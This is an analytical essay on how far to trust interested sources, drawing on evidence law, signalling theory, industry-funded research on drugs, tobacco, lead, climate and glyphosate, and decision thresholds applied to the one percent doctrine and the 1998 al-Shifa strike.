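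The case for the old rule was stronger than this history suggests. Many people believed that God would punish a false oath, so keeping an interested man out of the witness box protected him from the temptation to lie under oath. James Fitzjames Stephen, a leading authority on criminal law, still thought in 1863 that letting defendants testify would almost force them into perjury. He wrote that it was "not in human nature" to tell the truth under such pressure.

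A ban on testimony from interested witnesses can also protect a jury that does not know how to discount it for their interest. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1% and an interested witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 3. Jurors who hear him and discount properly will put the probability at about 3%, while jurors who never hear him will stay at 1%. But jurors who believe him as if he had no interest, with a ratio of 18, will put it at about 15%, which is much further from the correct 3% than if they had not heard him.

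Experience persuaded most lawyers that juries could cope with testimony from defendants. Maine let all criminal defendants testify in 1864, and most American states followed within 20 years. In 1898 Arthur Balfour told the House of Commons that American lawyers had once been as divided as British ones, but now agreed that their fears had been groundless. That was only the opinion of people used to the new rule, and a comparison of verdicts would have been better evidence. But Stephen had also changed his mind after years as a judge, having seen that a poor and badly advised man might misunderstand his own defence, and that questioning could save him.

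Bentham's proposal to let interested witnesses testify depended on cross-examination. In court, an interested witness faces questions from a hostile lawyer who has had time to prepare. A minister who reads a summary of what an informant said has no such protection, so the reform's success in court is weak evidence that ministers can safely listen to interested informants and correctly allow for their interest.

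### Claims that nobody can check

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much an audience can learn from an expert whose claims nobody can check and whose wishes differ from the audience's, when both sides understand the situation. They looked for an equilibrium, a state in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In every equilibrium, the expert in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, never the exact figure.

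Suppose a government department knows what a project will cost, and the treasury knows only that any figure from £0 to £100 million is equally likely. The treasury wants to pay exactly what the project needs. The department wants exactly £10 million more, because it would have to explain a larger surplus. If the treasury believed any exact figure the department gave, the department would add £10 million to the true cost, so the treasury cannot believe an exact figure.

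The treasury can believe a department that says only whether its project is "small" or "large", even if the department always wants £10 million more than it needs. Suppose the treasury pays £15 million for a small project and £65 million for a large one. A department that needs £20 million would like £30 million, which is closer to £15 million than to £65 million, so it says "small". A department that needs £40 million would like £50 million, so it says "large". The dividing line is a need of £30 million, because the department would then like £40 million, which is £25 million away from both payments. The treasury has no reason to change the payments either, because £15 million is the midpoint of needs between zero and £30 million, and £65 million is the midpoint of needs between £30 million and £100 million.

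Given these wishes, no scheme with three or more ranges would work. If the department wanted only £1 million extra, a scheme with as many as seven ranges could work. If it wanted £25 million extra, nothing it said would be informative.

The example works only because the department can have too much money. If it always wanted more, it would call every project large. Talk can reveal everything when both sides want the same thing, and nothing when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2024). Kuwait's exiled government was close to the second extreme. It wanted American troops to drive Iraq out whatever had happened in the hospitals, so its unsupported claim about the incubators was very weak evidence.

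The result can also fail because it assumes that lying has no downside for the speaker. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this as one end of a range, with the impossibility of lying at the other. Most real speakers are somewhere in between, because they dislike lying or expect to deal with the same audience again. The audience must also know what the speaker wants, or it cannot tell how far to trust the word "large". The theory gives only the most that talk could convey. If the treasury pays £50 million whatever it hears, the department has no reason to choose its words with care, and the treasury then has no reason to listen. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem was right.

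### Why silence can give a party away

A party with something to hide is in a weaker position when others can check the facts. In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately analysed the case of a party that can withhold a fact but cannot lie about it. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* shows why a sceptical audience can learn everything in that case.

Suppose sellers' products each have an official score from 1 to 10, with all scores equally common. A seller can show or hide the certificate but cannot forge one. Buyers pay according to the score they expect. If they assume that a hidden certificate has the average score of 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better will show it. Buyers then realise that a hidden score is between 1 and 5 and expect a 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 show theirs too. The average hidden score falls to 2, so sellers with a 3 show theirs, and then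 to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 do the same. In the end only the sellers with a 1 hide their certificates, and buyers know that a hidden score is a 1.

This no longer holds if buyers do not know whether the seller has a certificate. Suppose half the sellers have never had their products tested. A silent seller may then simply have no result to disclose, and sellers who scored 4 or less can pass as untested. Buyers will expect a silent seller's product to score about 4.6, which is too high for the sellers concealing a result and too low for most of the untested ones. The manufacturer that announced one pass out of ten took advantage of the same kind of uncertainty, since buyers could hold its silence about the other nine tests against it only if they knew those tests had taken place.

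The argument also assumes that buyers notice when a certificate is missing, and that showing one can't hurt the seller. Stephen worried about the similar harm that testifying could do to a defendant in 1863. He wrote that once a defendant may testify, the jury may take silence for a confession, yet an innocent man may keep silent because cross-examination could make him look guilty or bring up his past convictions. Most of the American states that let defendants testify therefore forbade prosecutors to comment on a defendant's silence.

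Silence about many facts at once is especially hard to interpret. Iraq had real killings and torture to hide when it kept investigators out of Kuwait, so its secrecy could not show whether the story about the babies was true.

### Rival parties

Lawyers often hope that two opponents will bring out the truth between them, even if neither can be trusted alone. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when this works for facts that the parties can prove. A decision-maker who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may need to hear from only one of them. If the decision-maker is naive or badly informed, adding a second party is not generally enough, but competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests can partly make up for that naivety or lack of information.

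Suppose a council must decide whether to allow a quarry. Of ten surveys of the site, six favour the quarry and four do not, and the quarry company hands over only the six. Councillors who know there were ten will guess what the others found, but those who don't will probably approve the quarry unless residents who oppose it provide the other four. The residents don't need to be more honest than the company to do this. If the second party is instead a haulage firm that hopes to carry the stone, it will leave out the same four surveys, and the council will learn nothing new.

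Opposed interests fail to bring out the truth if the weaker side cannot get the surveys or pay for its own. They also fail if both sides want to hide the same fact. For instance, neither the company nor the residents may want to mention that the ground is contaminated if doing so would lower the value of their land.

Iraq had an obvious reason to challenge the incubator story and could have invited foreign doctors to count the incubators. Instead it issued denials, which nobody had much reason to believe. At the CIA, two people with opposing views, Margaret Henoch and the weapons analyst, did argue about Curveball in December 2002. But Colin Powell was not there, and the summary of the meeting played down Henoch's side, so her evidence never reached him.

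### Statements that cost their maker something

When no rival is available, an audience can ask whether a statement helps or harms the person making it. A statement against interest harms its maker, so he is less likely to make it if it is false.

When Laplace's witness with a stake on number 79 announces 79, the probability that he is right is only 7.5%. If he announces 80 and so loses his stake, the probability is 91%, because his record is the same but he had no reason to invent an 80. That is slightly higher than for a witness with no stake.

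The courts that refused to hear interested witnesses understood this. Starkie's treatise lists declarations against interest among the second-hand testimony a court might accept. The Kuwaiti hospital staff are convincing for the same reason, since their denials helped an occupier they hated.

To be useful, evidence from an interested party must be harder for a liar to produce than for an honest person. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* builds a model of legal evidence on this idea. In the model, what a party has to spend to produce evidence depends on how it actually behaved, so the evidence can be useful even if somebody could fake it. For example, a factory that has looked after its machines already has the maintenance logs, whereas one that neglected its machines would have to forge years of entries.

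A sacrifice that costs everyone the same is less convincing. Economists have studied speakers who "burn money", visibly wasting some of their own wealth to back up what they say. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) analyses how this can increase what an audience learns. But a liar who expects to win a fortune by being believed can afford to burn a lot too.

It is often hard to tell how much a statement harms whoever makes it. A suspect may confess to a burglary to give himself an alibi for a murder he committed across town at the same time. A defector who gives up his home and career may expect a better life elsewhere. An organisation can admit to small faults so that people will trust it about large ones. When an AI company warns that its own products may be dangerous, the warning could hurt its sales or advertise how powerful the products are.

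A statement that harms the speaker's own interests can still be an honest mistake. A man who believes he left the gas on may ruin his reputation by admitting that he caused an explosion, and still be wrong about the cause. Even a very damaging statement can be false, as when an innocent person confesses to a crime to end hours of questioning.

### Statements made before the motive arose

An audience can also ask when the source first told the story. If a witness said the same thing before he had any reason to lie, a motive that arose later cannot explain why he said it. *Clinging to History* (Jones, 1995) reports that a court in London began applying this idea in 1783. Judges had previously let a witness support his testimony with any earlier statement consistent with it, but they came to reject statements made after the motive arose. One reason was that a liar could tell his story to a dozen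 neighbours and then call all twelve to confirm that he had told it.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the rule in *Tome v. United States* (1995). A man's daughter, aged six at the trial, accused him of sexually abusing her when she was four. Her parents had divorced and her father had primary custody, but she was staying with her mother in the summer of 1990 when the accusation came out. The defence argued that somebody had made it up so that she would not have to go back to him. In response, the prosecution called six witnesses who described seven statements the girl had made about the abuse, all during or after that summer, when she already had the alleged motive.

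The jury convicted the father, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. It held that under the federal rules of evidence, the prosecution could use a witness's earlier statements to answer a charge of improper motive only if the witness had made them before the motive arose. The Court did not find that the girl had lied. It called the defence's accusation "rather weak" and left open whether the lower court could admit her statements under another rule. But it objected that the testimony of the six witnesses showed that she had repeated her account and did little to show that she had no motive to invent it.

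Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought a fixed rule about timing was too crude, because a later statement can still be good evidence if the speaker blurted it out or had an even stronger reason to tell the truth. He imagined a man who is tempted to lie for a friend but knows that only the truth will save his own child's life. The appeals court had also wanted judges to weigh the strength of the motive, since it is "not true that an individual with a motive to lie always will do so". The majority replied that this would make trials unpredictable.

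Breyer was surely right that a statement made after the motive arose is weaker evidence, but that its likelihood ratio can still differ from 1. The majority had a good practical reason for its rule, because jurors who hear the same account from six sympathetic adults may count it six times. An official deciding whether to act on a report can use Breyer's approach, as long as he remembers that all six are repeating one source.

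It can also be hard to tell when a motive arose, as the Supreme Court admitted. In Tome's case, the mother had asked a court for custody in 1989, so the girl might have wanted to live with her well before the summer of the accusation. A statement may also come before one motive and after another. For example, an employee who complained about his manager before being dismissed wasn't taking revenge for the dismissal, but he may have wanted the manager's job.

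A statement made before the speaker had a motive to make it can still be an honest mistake, and many truthful people have no such statement to show. Kuwaiti officials could not have described the occupation of their hospitals before Iraq invaded, and the invasion gave them their motive. The World Jewish Congress existed to protect Jews, so it had a motive from its founding, and none of its warnings could have come before it.

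## What studies of industry-funded research have found

Companies pay for many of the tests of their own products. Researchers have compared these tests with ones that others funded on the same products, to measure how much the funder affects the results.

### Drug trials

The largest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The latest version, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017), covers 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. The company-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Only four papers compared findings about harm, too few to show whether funding mattered.

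How far readers should discount a company's trial depends on why company trials are favourable 27% more often than independent ones. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and an independent trial gives a favourable result for 90% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't. Then 60% of independent trials will be favourable, and so will 76% of company trials. If companies get the extra 16 points by making ineffective drugs look good, about 62% of their trials of ineffective drugs will be favourable, and the likelihood ratio of a favourable result falls from 3 to about 1.4. But companies may instead choose better drugs to test. If the higher rate arises because 77% of their drugs work, the likelihood ratio is still 3, and a favourable company trial deserves more confidence than a favourable independent one.

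To separate these explanations, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same antidepressants and antipsychotics that had different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by its manufacturer, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials that Wyeth did not fund. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial than when it was tested against the same rivals without that involvement. Oostrom also found that companies do test more effective drugs and choose weaker drugs to compare them with. Both practices would make company trials look better in a simple comparison like Cochrane's, but neither can explain the 49%.

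### Why the methods look sound

Cochrane did not find company-funded trials any worse than others on the standard checks of a trial's methods, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and kept track of those who dropped out. Company-funded trials did better on another check, blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who is getting which treatment.

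A trial can pass all these checks and still mislead. If a company tested its new painkiller against half the usual dose of an old one, the new one would probably look better, even with perfect randomisation and blinding. The company could also choose an outcome that is easy to improve. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with one another or with other drugs. All but three reported only surrogate outcomes, measurements such as cholesterol levels that stand in for what patients care about, such as heart attacks.

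The checks also examine one trial at a time, so they cannot detect whether the company left another trial unpublished. Nonpublication seems to matter most, because when Oostrom added unpublished trials to her data, most of the advantage of company funding disappeared. Differences in dose, trial length and type of patient explained very little of the advantage, though she could test only the differences that the trial reports recorded.

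A study's conclusions can be slanted even when its results are honest. A Cochrane review found that company-funded studies were 17% less likely than other studies to have conclusions that agreed with their results.

*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reports no statistically significant link between funding source and outcome in 67 trials of probiotics and similar additives in infant formula. Of the company-funded trials, 80% were positive, compared with 64% of the 11 that declared other funding. The ratio of 1.26 is almost exactly Cochrane's figure, but the sample is too small to distinguish it from chance.

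Animal experiments on statins provide a better counterexample. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in studies without company funding. One possible reason is that a company about to spend millions on human trials wants accurate results from its animal studies. Even so, 18 of the 19 company-funded studies drew conclusions in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 others, though that difference could be due to chance.

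### Reviews of passive smoking

Funding can matter much more in review articles, whose authors decide which studies to include and how to summarize them. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with ten of the other 75. After accounting for each article's quality, topic, date and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero found that only the link to the industry predicted the conclusion.

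Authors with tobacco industry links were about seven times as likely as other authors to call passive smoking harmless (94% versus 13%). The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* says they were 88 times more likely, but 88 is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities.

Passive smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease, so industry-linked authors had a false-report rate of roughly 94%. Even if they would have called harmless smoke harmless every time, their likelihood ratio would be only 100/94, or about 1.06, so readers should have given their conclusion almost no weight. But three-quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding sources, so most readers could not have known which ones to discount.

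### Leaded petrol

Comparisons like these are possible only if someone outside the industry has also funded research. For about 40 years, hardly anyone outside the industry funded research on the health effects of lead in petrol.

General Motors discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, stopped car engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. At least 13 workers died and more than 300 became psychotic at the plants that made the additive, according to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998). In May 1925 the makers suspended sales, and the US surgeon general called a conference on whether leaded petrol endangered the public.

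*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how Robert Kehoe, a young doctor working for the leaded petrol industry, answered its critics. Kehoe promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol as soon as anyone showed an "actual danger to the public". Until then, he said, nobody should throw away such a useful material "on the basis of opinion". A hospital doctor proposed the opposite rule, that the companies should withhold the petrol until somebody had conclusively shown it was not poisonous.

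Kehoe's rule might have worked if someone independent had kept looking for the danger. The conference asked for a publicly funded investigation, and in January 1926 a committee of seven experts reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol. The first independent investigators thus agreed with the companies, but they also warned that wider use might eventually cause slow poisoning, and said that research must continue. The Public Health Service declined to pay for more research and, on Kehoe's advice, left it to the industry.

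The lead industry built Kehoe a laboratory, paid nearly all his salary and financed most of his research. In 1966 he told a Senate committee that the laboratory had done the bulk of the research on lead in the general population. Critics therefore had to prove harm in a field where the companies paid for most of the evidence.

Kehoe argued that lead was a normal part of the human body because he had found it in factory workers who did not handle the additive. When critics objected that the factory had contaminated these workers too, he went to a village outside Mexico City and found lead in the villagers, but they cooked and ate from pottery that contained it.

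Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across the problem while measuring the age of the Earth. Stray lead kept contaminating his samples, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead in their bodies as people had before industry. Measurements of ancient mummies, tuna from deep in the Pacific and layers of Greenland ice supported his estimate. The amounts of lead that Kehoe called normal were common at the time but far above preindustrial levels.

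Kehoe may have sincerely believed his results. Other lead researchers made the same mistake because their instruments, chemicals and air also contained lead. A university laboratory with no industry money could have repeated Kehoe's measurements and got the same wrong results. Patterson's results were independent of Kehoe's because Patterson had removed this contamination and also had a different funder.

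When a journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's 1965 paper, he recommended publishing it so that Patterson would expose his own faults. Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, sent representatives to offer Patterson research money, and he lectured them on how its products were poisoning people. Afterwards, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew their contracts with him. Patterson's findings cost him funding, which is a reason to give them more weight.

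Nriagu and Needleman both admired Patterson, and Needleman was a prominent campaigner against lead, but later blood tests support their account. As the United States took lead out of petrol, the average level in American children's blood fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 two decades later. That could not have happened if most of the lead had been natural. Patterson doesn't deserve all the credit for the removal of lead from petrol, because leaded petrol also ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers began fitting in the 1970s.

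### Exxon's climate projections

Unlike Kehoe, who had poor evidence but told the public what he thought it showed, the oil company Exxon had good evidence about climate change, and its executives told the public something different from what that evidence showed.

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected all the global temperature projections they could find in ExxonMobil's internal documents and scientific papers. They compared these 16 projections, dating from 1977 to 2003, with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% were consistent with what happened, depending on the method of comparison. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 projections by academic and government scientists.

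Lee Raymond, the company's chief executive, nevertheless said in 1999 that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. A 1988 internal memo had set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. The company's scientists reported about as much uncertainty as other scientists did, but none of the company's scientists suggested that burning fossil fuels might cause no warming.

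Supran and colleagues are themselves interested parties. Two of them have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and some of their funding came from the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that supports climate campaigns. But anyone can compare the company's graphs with the temperature record for themselves. It is harder to check whether the public statements they quote are typical. Five of the 12 documents containing the company's projections were published papers, so the company did not keep all of its projections secret. A diligent investor could have read those papers, but most people would have heard only what the chief executive said.

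The scientists who wrote Exxon's internal memos were advising managers who needed accurate forecasts, and they were reporting bad news for the business, so their interest in the outcome was a reason to believe them. An outsider who dismissed everything from Exxon as biased would have rejected forecasts as good as any available at the time.

### The glyphosate review

Sometimes readers do not know that a company was involved. In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review of research on glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, and concluded that it posed no significant risk to human health. Other papers have cited the review more than 1,200 times. Internal Monsanto emails released through court cases in 2017 suggested that the company's employees had secretly helped to write the review.

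*Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted the review in late November 2025. *Influential study on glyphosate safety retracted 25 years after publication* dates the notice to 28 November, while critics of the decision give 29 November. The editor, Martin van den Berg, told Retraction Watch that he had received no direct complaint until two researchers, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, wrote to the journal that July (*Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). He agreed that the journal could have acted in 2017.

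Van den Berg cited "serious ethical concerns" about the authors' independence, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). His more specific grounds, quoted in Nestle (2026), were that it was unclear which parts of the review Monsanto employees had written and that Monsanto may have made undisclosed payments to the authors. He also objected that the authors had relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies and left out other long-term studies. He did not take a position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

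The retraction angered many toxicologists. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) call the retraction censorship because the editor had not identified a scientific error. They argue that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, that the review had disclosed this gap, and that later assessments with access to those studies reached similar conclusions. They add that Williams's college investigated the ghostwriting claim and found no support for it.

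Many of the 66 signatories work or have worked for chemical companies or consulting firms, and one of them, Helmut Greim, led a later review that they cite in their favour. The signatories object that the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's work. These ties do not establish whether glyphosate is safe. Regulators in the United States and Europe have judged that it is unlikely to cause cancer, but the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015.

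The signatories could be right about glyphosate even if the retraction was justified. Readers who believed that three outside experts had weighed the evidence would have counted the review as corroboration of Monsanto's claims. If Monsanto's employees wrote much of it, that corroboration came partly from Monsanto itself. Retracting the review removes a reason to think glyphosate is safe without giving a reason to think it is dangerous.

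### Keeping the data and registering the trials

Companies often have the best data, as defenders of industry research point out. Oostrom cites an estimate that industry pays for 70% of clinical trials. A doctor who ignored all these industry-funded trials would know much less about which drugs work. Discounting a company's results keeps most of that information, and the discount can be smaller when outsiders can reanalyse the data. A company's conclusions deserve a larger discount than its results because they are easier to slant. Oostrom roughly estimates that proper discounting would reduce approvals of psychiatric drugs by about 10%.

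The discount may need to be smaller for newer, registered trials. Since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers entered it in a public register in advance. Readers can therefore see when a company has run ten trials and published one, and can count the missing results against it. Oostrom found that the effect of company funding was smaller after this rule began, and smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Other reforms happened at around the same time, so registration may not be the only cause. Cochrane searched for papers only up to 2015, and many of the trials they covered were older, so its 27% may overstate the effect in newer trials.

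A company can still register a trial that compares its drug with a weak rival or measures a convenient outcome. Registration also does not give outsiders the data. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. The full protocol, or plan, was available for 359 of them, but the data were directly available for only five. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 89% of the trials. That may partly reflect which trials researchers cite, since a drug that works attracts more attention than one that fails, but outsiders cannot tell how much without the data.

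## How strong the evidence must be before acting

An official who gives a report less weight because of its source's interests must still decide whether the risk is likely enough to justify acting, and whether there is time to check the report first.

### The action threshold

Suppose acting costs C whether or not the danger is real, and acting on a real danger averts a loss of L. If the danger has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so acting is better when p × L is greater than C. In other words, act when:

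p > C/L

The action threshold is the probability of harm above which acting is justified. It equals C/L, where C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would avert. If clearing a station costs £50,000 in delays and would prevent £50 million of harm from a bomb, the threshold is 0.1%. The police should then clear the station even if only one bomb warning in 200 (0.5%) is true. If clearing the station would prevent only half the harm, the threshold doubles to 0.2%.

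This formula assumes that a false alarm costs no more than a justified response. War is different. Bombing a country that was about to attack may save lives, but bombing one that wasn't kills people for nothing and may start a war that nobody else wanted. If acting on a false report does extra harm H, acting costs C + (1 − p) × H on average, and the threshold becomes:

p > (C + H)/(L + H)

If C is 20 and L is 100, the threshold is 20% when false alarms do no extra harm (H is 0), 60% when H is 100, and 80% when H is 300. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt for a similar reason, since punishing an innocent person is itself a serious harm.

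The formula also gives a harm the same weight whoever suffers it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, reviewing Cass Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books, complained that Sunstein gives too little attention to who suffers in calculations of this kind. In a war, most of the people who suffer H live far from the officials who estimate it.

### Checking first

Besides acting or not acting, officials can often find out more first. Suppose a danger has a 15% chance of causing a loss of 100, acting costs 20, and an inquiry that would settle the matter costs 2.

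| | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it is not | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| Inquire, then act only if needed | 22 | 2 | 5 |

The inquiry has by far the lowest average loss because it usually avoids the need to act and never leaves a real danger unanswered. Even if it missed one real danger in five, its average loss would rise only to 7.4. Its advantage is greater when false alarms are harmful. If H were 100, the average loss would be 105 from acting at once and still 5 from inquiring.

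But a real danger may strike before an inquiry ends. If it certainly would, the average cost of inquiring would rise by 12, from 5 to 17, because a real danger would cost 100 instead of 20. Doing nothing costs 15 on average, so inquiring is worthwhile only if the rise is less than 10, which means the chance that a real danger strikes first must be below 10/12, or about 83%.

The official should then do nothing, because 15% is still below the threshold of 20%. Urgency is a reason to act without checking only if the danger is probable enough to act on. If the danger were 30% likely, acting at once would be better than inquiring whenever a real danger was more than 50% likely to strike before the inquiry finished.

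### Whether high stakes can stand in for evidence

Officials who want to act on a weak report often argue that the danger is too great to wait for proof. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The report describes a catastrophe, so L is enormous.
2. When L is enormous, the action threshold is tiny.
3. Even a weak report makes the danger more probable than that.
4. Waiting for better evidence could let the catastrophe happen.
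5. The government should therefore act now.

The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that people buy smoke alarms and insurance without any evidence that their own house will burn down. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, partly because politicians tend to delay when the costs are immediate and the benefits are in the distant future.

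The second premise holds only if false alarms do little harm. If acting on a false report would do as much harm (H) as the catastrophe itself (L), the threshold for acting cannot fall below 50%, however large L is.

The third premise can fail too. High stakes reduce how much evidence a government needs, but a report with a likelihood ratio of 1 provides none. If the probability was already above the threshold, the government should have acted before the report arrived, and if it was below, the report is no reason to act now.

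Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how soon the danger would strike, and the conclusion does not distinguish between the many possible actions. The same 5% chance might justify posting guards, questioning suspects and asking for an inspection, but not dropping bombs.

### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001 the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan shortly before the September 11 attacks. The journalist Ron Suskind reported Cheney's answer in a 2006 book and read the passage aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. If there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that it was not about "finding a preponderance of evidence". Suskind was not at the briefing, so the wording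 depends on whoever described it to him.

Cheney was right to reject the preponderance of evidence as the standard, because it requires a probability above 50%, which is far too high for a nuclear bomb. If the bomb would kill 100,000 people, a 1% chance of it amounts to 1,000 deaths on average, and a government should go to great trouble to prevent those. Analysts can also waste weeks arguing over whether a risk is 1% or 5% when the right response would be the same. In this case there was also some evidence. According to the London Review of Books, a Libyan informant had told the CIA that an organisation one of the scientists belonged to had asked Libya whether it wanted help with nuclear weapons.

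Cheney's doctrine treats a 1% chance of catastrophe as a certainty, which exaggerates it a hundredfold. If a bomb would kill 100,000 people, a 1% chance of it justifies only measures that do less harm than 1,000 deaths. A certainty would justify measures that do almost as much harm as the bomb, so the doctrine would allow a war that killed 50,000 people, 50 times the correct limit. Wars also have worst cases that are more than 1% likely, so anyone who applied the doctrine consistently would have to treat those as certain too, and would not go to war.

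Waldron's main example is the invasion of Iraq, which he says caused tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths. He guesses that officials who sincerely thought Iraq might have the weapons would have put the chance at one in three or one in five. Those figures are far above 1% but well below 60%, the threshold in the earlier example when a false alarm does as much extra harm as the danger. UN inspectors were also working in Iraq until days before the invasion, so the government had a way to check.

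Waldron is less convincing when he criticises the deployment of soldiers to Grand Central Station in New York at various times in 2003. Officials sent them because they suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding messages in digital pictures. The suspicion came to nothing, but guarding a station does little harm, so even a fairly small chance of an attack would have justified it.

Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration did not treat every 1% threat as a certainty. This makes the policy look more sensible than the slogan. But the administration must then have had some other way of choosing which threats to treat as certain, and Suskind's account suggests that the choice had little to do with evidence. In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, he said that the doctrine made "mere suspicion" the standard for using American power.

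### The strike on al-Shifa

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later President Bill Clinton ordered cruise missile strikes on al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and on al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The case against the factory rested largely on one soil sample that an agent had collected nearby. The CIA reported that the soil contained EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make the nerve gas VX.

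The 9/11 Commission found that Mary McCarthy, an intelligence official at the White House, had initially urged caution. She wrote that the government would need "much better intelligence on this facility before we seriously consider any options". Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, told the commission that he had thought about what would happen if the government spared the factory and somebody released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later.

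Berger had reason to worry, because a Japanese cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and bin Laden had reportedly spoken of wanting a "Hiroshima". Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who both worked for the National Security Council at the time of the strike, defended it in The New York Review of Books in December 2001. They wrote that the CIA had found no commercial use for EMPTA anywhere in the world and that bin Laden had put money into the state body that the CIA believed controlled the factory. They also quoted Paul Pillar, a former CIA official, as saying that samples from other suspicious sites in Sudan did not contain the chemical.

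The negative samples show that the test did not find EMPTA everywhere. But each additional site tested added another chance of a false positive, as with the manufacturer that ran ten tests and announced one pass. The prior probability was also not high. Earlier reports about Sudan were about mustard gas, and according to the Los Angeles Times (1998), al-Shifa was not a previously suspected site. Senior State Department officials thought they had independent confirmation that bin Laden had access to VX from Sudan, but the commission concluded that they and the White House staff were probably relying on the same report.

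After the strike, the factory's owner, Salah Idris, paid for tests of samples from the ruins. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reported that European laboratories found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product, which probably lasts for years in soil. In laboratory experiments, less than 2% of the EMPTA added to Sudanese soil was recoverable after five days, yet the CIA's laboratory had reportedly analysed its sample a month after collection. Either the soil had contained a great deal of EMPTA, something about the sample's storage had preserved it, or the CIA's result was wrong.

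Idris had an obvious interest because he was suing the United States. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, Benjamin added that firefighters' hoses and seasonal rain had washed the site before anyone took the samples. But the American government also had an interest in being right, and it was less willing to let others check. According to Human Rights Watch, it rejected Sudan's call for a UN investigation and refused to let an independent laboratory analyse the soil. Benjamin and Simon explain that openness would have endangered the agent and future operations. That is a good reason to hide the agent's name, but a weaker reason to withhold the soil after officials had told reporters about it.

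The best later evidence for the strike came from Jamal al-Fadl, a former member of al-Qaeda. In 2001, under a plea agreement with the American government, he testified that colleagues had told him the group was helping to make chemical weapons in Khartoum, but he named a site a few miles from al-Shifa. Benjamin and Simon thought it most plausible that both sites were involved, but admitted that the United States might have hit the wrong one. The commission found that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment of al-Shifa, though Clinton and his advisers still stood by it.

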